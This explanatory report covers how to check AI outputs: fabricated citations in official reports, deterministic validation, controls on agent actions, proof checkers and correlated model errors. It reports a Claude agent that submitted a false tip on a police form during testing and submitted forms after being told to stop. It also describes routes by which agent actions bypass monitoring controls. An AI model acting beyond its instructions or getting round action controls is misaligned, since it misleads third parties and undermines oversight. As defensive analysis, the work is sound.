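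Cooke establishes that the invented West Ham match entered the review of the decision to ban Maccabi fans, but whether it influenced the original decision remains open. The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) went further, describing the error as having been used to justify the ban. The advisory group had already advised on 16 October that the away fans should get no tickets, and the police briefing that day did not mention West Ham. The invented match appeared eight days later, in a report for a second meeting that was supposed to consider the matter afresh. Cooke does write that the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation, but he does not date the Copilot search.

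AI also caused only a small part of the report's problems. Cooke lists eight inaccurate statements and traces only one, about the match, to a model. The force wrote, for instance, that police had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in reference to an Israeli national team match in Paris. The force also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river, but the only person thrown into the water was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke blames confirmation bias and notes that some of the material had bypassed the force's own intelligence staff. The report would have misled the group even without Copilot. The force already had the official Dutch reports, and comparing its own report with them would have exposed several of the other errors.

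### Cases that came to light

Outsiders exposed the faults in all of these documents. Nobody knows how many other official reports from the same period used a model and had correct references, so we cannot calculate a failure rate from these cases. Controlled tests of how often models get citations wrong are a better guide.

The selection also favours fabricated sources over omissions, because anyone can look up a title and find that it doesn't exist, but only someone who knows about a relevant inspection can notice that a briefing leaves it out. Omissions may therefore be more common than they seem. The record also contains very few internal briefings. The press obtained the West Midlands report only because somebody leaked it.

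In most of the cases, it is also impossible to separate a model's error from a person's carelessness. An investigator would need to compare the prompt, the model's raw answer and the published text, but only the published text is available for the three government documents. Usually a model has to invent a reference and a person has to put it into a document without looking it up. The distinction matters more to a minister deciding whom to discipline than to somebody designing a check, because a catalogue search can catch an invented book whether a model or a researcher supplied it.

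### A false tip to the police

The documents existed as drafts before anyone relied on them, but an agent can produce an output and act on it in the same step, leaving no draft for a person to read.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated process in which Claude Haiku 4.5 generated and performed example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, was about an unsolved murder, and Claude filled in and submitted the tip form. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, whose supposed author recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page did not describe any suspect. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was making up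 example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

The web page was an ordinary police page, and nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone had planted an instruction in it. Anthropic's own instructions were less clearly sound. According to The Pulse of NH, they barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal details or sending anything destructive, but left it free to submit forms. A careful reviewer might have spotted that gap beforehand, but closing it would not have reliably prevented the problem. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times anyway because it expected one more confirmation page.

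The police site marked Claude's false tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Officials did not explain why it went to spam, so it is unclear whether a similar tip would be caught again. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

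Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other unintended actions, and the company judges that they had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic found the tip itself, without relying on a suspicious outsider, but its report covers only the incidents it had identified by then.

Reading the transcript was enough to reveal the false tip, but Claude had sent it long before. A useful check would have had to run after Claude filled in the form and before the form left Anthropic's systems. Ordinary software could have done this by blocking every submission to a site that was not on an approved list, without judging whether the tip was true. Anthropic has since adopted a blunter version of this measure by cutting off internet access for all its internal evaluations.

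## Which outputs can ordinary software check?

Ordinary software can check many outputs deterministically, meaning that the same output always gets the same result. For example, it can block every website outside an approved list without judging what an agent would send there. The simplest tests need only the output itself. Stricter ones need something to compare it with, such as a trusted record or a written policy, which somebody has to supply.

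### From format to trusted records

Suppose the purchasing agency has the model add a short summary to its briefing, in a fixed format that other software can read. The summary gives the number of batches inspected, the number rejected, the rejection rate and a comment on quality control. The inspectors actually rejected two of forty batches. The table shows which checks each of five faulty summaries would pass.

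| Faulty summary | Format | Permitted values | Arithmetic | Match with the inspection report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 inspected, "a couple" rejected | Fails | | | |
| 40 inspected, 2 rejected, rate 500% | Passes | Fails | | |
| 40 inspected, 2 rejected, rate 20% | Passes | Passes | Fails | |
| 40 inspected, 22 rejected, rate 55% | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 40 inspected, 2 rejected, rate 5%, "quality control has collapsed" | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

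The summary with 22 rejected batches is well formed. Its counts are whole numbers, its rate lies between 0 and 100 per cent, and 22 out of 40 is 55 per cent. A format test is still useful, because the next program may crash if it receives "a couple" instead of a number, but passing the test is almost no evidence that an answer is true. Many developers now force a model to produce valid formats, which makes format failures rare but doesn't make the content more reliable.

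To catch the false 22, software must compare it with the inspection report. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe how a system sold by their company, FlowX.AI, checks extracted values against source documents such as invoices and insurance claims. The software looks for each value in the source text, first as an exact match and then as a near match, to allow for differences in formatting. It also looks for the value beside an expected label, such as "Amount Due". The label matters because 22 might well appear in the inspection report as a page number or a date. Other tests compare the values with each other, for example by adding up the lines of an invoice or confirming that its date precedes the due date.

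Răduță and colleagues argue that because these tests don't use a language model, they are strongest at catching invented values that sound plausible, which is where a judge model is weakest. The reasoning is sound, but the figures in their insurance example are illustrative and don't include a measured detection rate.

Checking a claim against a document also can't catch errors in the document itself, so the false claim about the safety certificate would still pass. Looking up the invented audit's reference number would find nothing, although citation lookups have their own complications. The claim that quality control had collapsed passes every test in the table because the software has no number to compare it with.

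### When the next reader is a program

An official may notice that a briefing is absurd, but a program that receives the same output will usually just process it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists this problem among the ten main risks of applications built on language models. Its entry, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, covers applications that pass a model's output to other components without enough validation. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, and so gains indirect access to whatever program receives it. OWASP therefore advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to validate its responses as untrusted input.

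MITRE's *CWE-1426*, an entry in the organisation's catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the same fault and warns that developers often overestimate the protection they get from input filters and from the model's own training. Its one observed example is a graphical interface for ChatGPT that validated what users typed but not what the model returned, so a script in an answer could run in the user's browser. MITRE compares such cases to second-order SQL injection, in which hostile text first sits harmlessly in a database and does its damage later, when another program builds a command from it. (The entry is provisional, and MITRE discourages people from using it to classify real vulnerabilities.)

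Suppose the official asks in plain English how many of the supplier's deliveries were late last year, and a model translates the question into SQL. The safest design is again the parameterised query, in which a developer writes the query in advance and the model supplies only the supplier number and the year. OWASP recommends parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output.

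This works only for questions that the developer foresaw. If the model writes the whole query, there is no fixed structure to protect. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks such a system for a query that deletes every table, and the application runs it without checking it. Software can parse a generated query and reject it unless it only reads data. The agency can also run all generated queries from a read-only database account, which protects the data even if the parser misses something. MITRE likewise recommends running the model's output without special privileges.

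Neither measure establishes that the query answers the question. The model might return:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM deliveries WHERE supplier = 4821 AND late = 1`

This query is valid SQL, only reads data, and returns a plausible whole number. But it has no date condition, so it counts the supplier's late deliveries in every year on record. A developer can catch the error by first running the query on a small test database that has deliveries from several years and a known right answer. Software can also check that the query has a date condition whenever the question mentions a time period, but somebody has to think of that rule beforehand.

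### Testing an action before it happens

For an agent, the equivalent of these tests is a policy test that happens after the agent proposes an action and before the action runs. Software compares the action's type and details with a written rule, then allows or blocks the action, however persuasive the agent's reasons are. The agency might let its agent read any contract but block every change to a supplier's status unless the official has approved that particular change.

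However, it applies only to actions that pass through the place where the software runs. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 routes by which an agent's actions can take effect. An agent may call a tool over the web, for example, but it may also write a file directly, open its own network connection or leave a program running in the background. They then worked out which routes each of eight arrangements would cover. One arrangement had no controls, and the others ranged from a gateway in front of the agent's tools to controls in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

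On paper, a simple gateway definitely covers one route out of 15. The permission system built into the agent's own software covers five, and a control in the kernel covers 13. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use the arrangements with narrower coverage. But a kernel control receives only low-level events, such as "this process opened that file", so it can't identify the tool call behind an event. It also records programs unrelated to the agent.

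To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 scripted actions, seven of them tool calls, under each arrangement. No language model took part, so every run contained the same actions, and a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. An arrangement that combined the agent's own permission system with a gateway checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, a kernel control, checked none of the tool calls and seven of the other eight actions. The one it missed was a kind of network message that its current version does not cover. Together the two would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though they did not run that combination.

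Adding more controls of the same kind would not have helped, because five of the 15 routes bypass every arrangement outside the kernel. These routes include background programs that keep running after the agent's tool call has ended. An agency that bought a gateway and switched on its agent's permission system would still leave those routes unchecked.

These results have two large gaps. The scripted actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the coverage reported for the other eleven comes from analyzing the designs. Also, an action counted as "checked" if it reached a control, even if the control's rule or decision was bad.

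Blocking an action can be simpler than checking it. In the setups that closed outgoing connections by default, the network settings stopped both direct network actions without evaluating their content. An approved list of websites is also best enforced in the network settings, because a list that exists only inside the agent's browser tool doesn't restrict connections the agent opens some other way.

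### Why checking can be easier than producing

The tests so far all rely on an existing rule or record. Software can also test some outputs without having the right answer to compare them with, and with far less work than it took to produce them. A standard example is a test for matrix multiplication that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s.

Suppose a health ministry wants to compare what 1,000 suppliers would charge 1,000 hospitals for 1,000 products. Table A lists how many units of each product each hospital needs, and table B lists each supplier's unit price for each product. Their matrix product, C = AB, gives the bill each hospital would pay each supplier. By the schoolbook method, one bill takes 1,000 multiplications, and C contains a million bills, so the whole table takes a billion. An AI system returns a table for C, and the ministry wants to know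 whether it is right.

Freivalds' test begins by tossing a coin for each supplier. The results form a list r of 1,000 ones and zeros, which in effect selects a random group of suppliers. The software then works out what each hospital would pay to that whole group, in two ways:

- It adds up the group's prices for each product, which gives Br, and multiplies these sums by the quantities each hospital needs, which gives A(Br).
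- It adds up the bills in the table C for the same suppliers, which gives Cr.

If the two results differ for any hospital, C is wrong, because a correct C always makes them agree. This order of calculation saves work because the software never multiplies A by B. It multiplies a table by a list three times per round, and each multiplication of a table by a list takes n² multiplications of numbers for tables with n rows and n columns. For n = 1,000, that is three million per round.

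A wrong table passes with probability at most one half. Let D = AB − C be the table of errors, and suppose the bill of hospital i with supplier j is wrong, so the entry d in that position of D is not zero. Once the coins for all the other suppliers have been tossed, their errors for hospital i add up to some number s. The total error for this hospital is then s if the coin for supplier j gives 0, and s + d if it gives 1. These totals differ because d is not zero, so at least one of the two results gives a non-zero total and exposes the error.

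Each further round uses new coin flips and at least halves the chance that a wrong table goes undetected. After twenty rounds, that chance is at most one in 1,048,576. The twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, roughly a seventeenth of the billion that the schoolbook method needs.

(Because of the coins, the test is not strictly deterministic. But a correct table never fails it, and a wrong one almost never passes. The software must toss the coins after it receives C, since a producer who knew them in advance could make the errors cancel. It must also allow for rounding if the prices are not exact numbers.)

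The test checks only that C is the product of A and B, not that A contains the quantities the hospitals need or that B contains current prices. An outdated price list would therefore produce a table of wrong bills that passes every round.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof may similarly take decades to find, but once somebody has written out every step, checking the steps is mechanical. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in this form. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small part of Lean called the kernel tests whether each step follows from basic logical axioms. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of Claude, and supplied about 17 million lines of Lean code. No person could read that much, but the organisation that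 develops Lean ran the code through the checker and announced the next day that it had full confidence in the proof.

A larger release shows the difference such code makes. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. Roughly 42 per cent of the main results have Lean versions, according to OpenAI's notes as cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements.

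A proof checker such as Lean is likely to catch a sign error that a reader overlooks, because the step containing the error doesn't follow from the step before. Mathematician Alex Townsend said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Human reviewers could hardly keep up with the rest. Mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages. By OpenAI's account, an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, in the proofs without Lean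 code.

Proof checkers can also find faults in work that people, or other models, have already reviewed. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that translates research papers into Lean. Its developers tried it on their own work. It proved all twelve results of one paper as printed. In another, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper, reports that several AI reviews had missed gaps in two of its arguments. The gaps came to light within a day or so after an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, began translating the paper into Lean.

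The checker is itself software and can have bugs. In July 2026, the verification specialist Ramana Kumar posted an AI-assisted Lean proof that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture states that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The proof appeared to show that some number never reaches 1, but did not name the number. According to *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Kumar then found that the same method could make Lean accept a plainly false statement, because Lean's kernel had skipped a check on certain definitions. Another researcher reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers released a corrected version the same day.

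Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. Running a proof through more than one of them guards against such bugs, because separately written programs are unlikely to share the same bug. Rerunning old proofs on the corrected version also takes little effort. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's repository of ten earlier results still specified Lean 4.32.0, which predates the correction, on 2 August. This is not evidence that those proofs relied on the bug, and anyone with the code can check by rerunning them on the corrected version.

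### The right proof of the wrong statement

A more persistent difficulty is that Lean checks a formal statement written in its own language, while readers care about the statement in the paper. If the translation is wrong, a proof that passes the kernel's check establishes a different theorem from the one in the paper.

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a Lean proof in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. *Studying proof data with proof theory* gives an example in which the written proof requires four additional derivatives in an estimate and the Lean proof uses five. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one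 from the written proof, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The theorem therefore probably stands, but Lean has not checked the written argument, so the Lean proof is not a reason to rely on it.

The Lean translation of the algebra paper had a related fault. Nine days after GPT-5.6-Sol started the translation, a comparison with the manuscript showed that the main theorem still needed extra assumptions in two of its branches, which the model had not derived from the paper's own assumptions. Lean had accepted the proof because the theorem is valid with those extra assumptions, but they make it weaker than the theorem in the manuscript.

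Preventing this takes a person who knows what the statement should mean. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026) describes a team that supervised language-model agents writing a Lean proof of a result in quantum computing theory. Software confirmed that the proof had no unfinished steps and relied only on standard axioms. The team and one of the mathematicians behind the original result then read the formal theorem and every definition it used to rule out a weakened conclusion or an unintended assumption. *PaperFormalizer* makes this reading easier by showing each assumption in the Lean version beside the passage of the paper it should represent.

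This still saves a lot of reading, because the statements a person has to read are usually much shorter than the proof. But the same gap exists wherever somebody turns a requirement into a test. If the supplier's contract counts a delivery as late only after five working days, but the agency's software counts every delivery that misses its date as late, the software will apply the wrong rule even if its arithmetic is correct.

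### Limits in principle

Software can't check some requirements perfectly, even if everyone agrees on what they mean. Suppose the agency forbids its model to write any program that would ever delete a contract. The model writes a program that performs a long calculation and then deletes a contract. To classify this program correctly, a guard has to determine whether the calculation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so no guard can classify every such program correctly.

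*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* generalises the argument. A policy is decidable if an algorithm can always determine, in finite time, whether an output violates it, as with a list of banned phrases. A ban on all false statements of arithmetic is undecidable. The paper proves that if a model can produce any text, a guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists only for decidable policies. For an undecidable policy, every guard, however capable the model it uses, is wrong about infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

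The proof still allows a guard to have a very low error rate, because the infinitely many outputs it could misjudge may almost never occur. If the length of outputs is limited, a perfect guard can exist, although there is no general recipe for building one. If every generated program must stop within a known number of steps, software can run it in isolation and observe what it does.

Monitoring actions instead of judging text also avoids the problem in many cases. A monitor that stops an agent before it takes any action on a forbidden list makes no mistakes if it observes every action and can stop each one. The guardscope measurements suggest that this condition is hard to meet. The method also fails when a message's content is what makes it harmful, because the monitor then has to judge the text.

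Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters on prompts or outputs cannot always detect harmful material. They acknowledge that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways. They also point out that an output filter is trivial to build where people can easily tell whether an output is harmful.

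Both proofs show that, in the worst case, some outputs or models will defeat a filter. Only measurement can show how often this happens when an agency checks ordinary briefings about glove suppliers. An attacker searches for the worst case, so a low error rate on ordinary outputs is little reassurance against someone who chooses the output. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* therefore recommends that a requirement which depends on an output's meaning should specify a tolerated error rate for a stated use and a stated adversary.

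Software can't test whether quality control has "collapsed", as the supplier briefing says, because nobody has defined the word, not because the question is undecidable. If the agency allowed the word only when inspectors had rejected more than 10 per cent of batches, a program could compare that threshold with the actual 5 per cent and flag the sentence. The forecast that the supplier will fail next year's contract is harder to reduce to a rule. Software can confirm that three deliveries out of sixty were late, but deciding whether that justifies the forecast takes judgement.

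## Does agreement between models show that an answer is right?

When ordinary software can't settle a question, such as the forecast about next year's contract, the official can ask the model again, or ask other models, and compare the answers. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. If they agree, the official learns less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes.

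### Asking the same model again

Early methods used only one model. A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time, as one did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, while a model that has learned a fact tends to repeat it.

SelfCheckGPT (2023) checks an answer by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how well they agree. To measure agreement, *HalluScan* (2026) collects five answers, splits each into separate claims and compares every pair of answers. For each pair, it divides the number of claims that appear in both by the number of different claims that appear in either. Two briefings with five different claims between them, three of which appear in both, would score 0.6. The model's hallucination score is one minus the average over all ten pairs.

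Semantic entropy, also from 2023, compares whole answers by meaning. A small language model trained to compare sentences puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "the certificate lapsed in May" and "it expired in May" count as one answer. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is −Σ p log p over all groups. Five answers score 0 if they all mean the same thing, 0.95 if they split three, one and one, and 1.61 if they all differ in meaning.

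Researchers usually rate such checks by their AUROC, the chance that a check scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on questions from seven public test sets. Its version of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.58 and semantic entropy 0.60, hardly better than guessing. Labelling errors may be part of the problem, because software marked an answer as wrong whenever its text was not similar enough to a reference answer. Combining 31 signals in a trained classifier raised the figure to 0.81, but required almost 30 runs of the model per question. Within single test sets, the classifier never did better than 0.75, so some of the 0.81 may come from recognising the kinds of question the model usually gets wrong.

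Repeated sampling can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Bera and colleagues' signals were close to useless on questions that had no answer, because the model consistently invented one and showed no uncertainty about it. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which a model had given a probability of at least 95 per cent. Among these answers, more than 68 per cent of the errors persisted through ten fresh samples, and agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for another. A measure taken from inside the models did better, at 0.69 and 0.73, but customers of online services usually can't obtain it.

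Unanimous answers are least reliable on the hardest questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each question in several medical test sets. In three of the sets, all eight answers agreed on 55 to 59 per cent of questions, and 13 to 22 per cent of these unanimous answers were wrong. In a fourth set, written to challenge experts, all eight agreed on 29 per cent of questions, and 79 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong.

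A majority vote among the samples doesn't help with such questions, and *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that it can be less accurate than a single answer. If a model gives the right answer to a yes/no question 40 per cent of the time, the majority of nine samples is right only about 27 per cent of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives more often.

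Invented details also tend to come in runs. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested small open-weight models and compared the first unsupported claim in each run with those that directly followed. The later claims were nearly four times as numerous, but their semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower. For example, once a model has written that a government audit exists, it can easily go on to invent a date and a reference number while showing little uncertainty. If this check flags one claim in a briefing, the official should therefore also distrust the unflagged details that follow it.

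### Asking a second model

A second model may not share the wrong answers that the first gives consistently. The simplest way to check across models is to put the same question to a second model and flag the answer if the two differ. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes an extension of self-checking called SAC3, which rewords the question and also puts it to other models.

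Another option is to show the first model's answer to a judge model and ask whether it is correct. (A judge that also reads the cited source has a different task, closer to source verification.)

A less obvious method measures how surprising the second model finds the first one's answer, in the statistical sense of how improbable it is. A language model works by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software can therefore feed the question and the finished answer to a second model and record the probability it gives to each token that the first model chose. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, call the resulting score cross-model perplexity, or CMP:

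CMP = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the question, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the T tokens of the first model's answer. p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) is the probability the second model gives token t after reading the question and the earlier tokens, and the sum runs over all T tokens. If an answer has three tokens and the second model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01, CMP is about 5.2. If the last probability is 0.9 instead, CMP is about 1.2. A high score suggests that the answer may be wrong. The method takes little compute because the second model only reads the answer and doesn't write its own.

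On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, CMP had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty about its answer. Gorbett and Jana also compared CMP with the other methods on pairs in which the second model was at least five percentage points more accurate than the first.

| What the check uses | MMLU | Trivia questions | School mathematics problems |
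|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers from the first model (semantic entropy) | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The second model's own answer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| The second model's verdict on the first answer | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| The second model's surprise (CMP) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Comparing answers did best on two of the three tests and nearly matched the best on the third. Its high figure for mathematics is probably due largely to the second model's greater skill, because when a strong model and a weak one disagree, the weak one is usually wrong. The judges' verdicts were close to guesses, but these judges were small models without a reference answer. The judges in the study by Valjakka and colleagues were far more capable, had a reference answer, and did much better.

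Gorbett and Jana tested seven small models, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to the models that agencies use. The purchasing agency could still apply CMP to answers from an online service, since CMP requires only the text of the answer and a second model that the agency runs itself. That second model would probably be weaker than the one it checks, and Gorbett and Jana did not test that arrangement. For one pair of models with almost equal accuracy, CMP's AUROC on trivia questions fell to 0.42, worse than guessing, apparently because both models lacked the same knowledge. CMP can also penalise a correct answer for unusual wording.

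### Models that make the same mistakes

If two models' errors were unrelated, a second model's opinion would be very valuable. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' errors are related. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions.

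When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. On the HELM questions, which each have three wrong options, they did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among those options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have more options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

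Random choice is a fairly weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. For an official who relies on agreement, though, it makes little difference whether two models share a flaw or choose the same wrong option because it is plausible.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which corrects for accuracy and accounts for the probabilities that models give to each option. They also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. This worries them because people are likely to leave more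 of the checking to other models as mistakes become harder to spot.

There is less evidence on models from rival companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions and found that the models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. With only 12 shared wrong answers, the result was not statistically significant.

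The CV ratings show how shared errors can affect decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model rated highest. Around 20 per cent of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but a person whom one model underrates can't count on another firm's model to correct the mistake.

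Shared errors also distort the verdicts of judge models. Suppose a judge marks another model's answers by comparing them with its own, and would itself answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The other model answers 70 correctly, of which the judge gets 65 right and 5 wrong, so both are wrong on 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of those 15, the judge accepts 65 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. Its estimate of the model's accuracy, 70 per cent, is then correct by luck, because the 5 wrong answers it accepts offset the 5 correct answers it rejects. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of the 15, the judge accepts 9 wrong answers and overestimates the model's accuracy at 74 per cent.

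Kim and colleagues found this pattern on real data. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that compares answers with its own will reject a correct answer when its own is wrong. Goel and colleagues also found that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

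Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of each pair. A standard formula for the effective number of independent votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Here it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and found that differences in model family, prompt style or training did not remove the shared errors.

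### Three models and a yes/no question

A calculation shows why even occasional shared errors matter so much. Suppose the official asks three models whether the supplier's certificate is valid, and each model is wrong on 10 per cent of such questions.

If three models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and all three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. They therefore agree 73 per cent of the time, and about 0.14 per cent of their unanimous answers are wrong (0.001 / 0.730), so an official who believed the errors were independent would have good reason to stop checking them.

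Now suppose that a shared cause, such as an outdated register entry, makes all three models wrong on 5 per cent of questions. Each model's total error rate stays at 10 per cent if the model is independently wrong on about 5.3 per cent of the remaining questions, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10.

| | Independent errors | Shared cause on 5% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 10% | 10% |
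| All three right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Models disagree | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.14% | 5.8% |

A unanimous answer is now wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time, more than 40 times as often as before. Testing each model separately would not reveal the difference, because the individual error rates are the same. The official would also see the models agree more often, which looks like a reason for greater confidence. Unanimity still has some value, because a single model's answer is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

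### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the same kind of shared-cause model to study groups of language models. The central quantity is the co-failure rate, written β, which is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. It sets a ceiling on what a group can achieve. A vote selects one of the models' answers, and so does a router, which is software that picks one model for each question. If every available answer is wrong, the selected one is wrong too. No vote or router can therefore be right on more than 1 − β of the questions, however clever its method of selection. (A system that writes a new answer after reading the others is not bound by this limit.)

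Developers often measure the correlation between pairs of models instead, hoping that a low correlation means the models will correct each other. Chen proves that for three or more models, no set of pairwise correlations can determine β. Two hypothetical groups of three models, each tested on 1,000 yes/no questions, show why.

| Number of questions | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 850 | 800 |
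| Exactly one model wrong | 0 | 150 |
| Exactly two models wrong | 150 | 0 |
| All three models wrong | 0 | 50 |

In both groups, every model is wrong on 100 questions, and every pair is wrong together on 50. The groups therefore have the same error rates and pairwise correlations, and the same effective number of votes calculated from them. The models are also unanimous on 850 questions in each group, but their unanimous answers are never wrong in group A and are wrong about 6 per cent of the time in group B. The only way to tell the groups apart is to count the questions that all three models get wrong.

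Chen counted the questions that every model failed, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both since replaced by newer models. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 questions, so β was 5.2 per cent. A prediction based on all the pairwise correlations was only 2.3 per cent. The best model answered 83.6 per cent of the questions correctly, so perfect selection among the 67 could have added at most 11.2 percentage points.

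Seventeen questions is a small number, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for β is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. Chen also used software to mark the answers, and an earlier version misjudged the models' accuracy by an average of five percentage points before Chen corrected it. Every model may have appeared to fail some of the 17 questions only because the answer key was wrong or the software didn't recognise a correct answer in an unusual form. However, β is probably higher for a smaller group drawn from the 67 models than for all of them, and it can't be lower, because any question that all 67 get wrong is also one that any three of them get wrong.

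The form of the question also affects how often every model gets it wrong. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions from a test called GPQA, Chen found that at least one of the 52 models tested chose the right answer. When the same kind of question required a written answer, every model failed on the same 10 out of 79, or 12.7 per cent. When that many models choose among a few options, at least one will usually pick the right letter, if only by luck.

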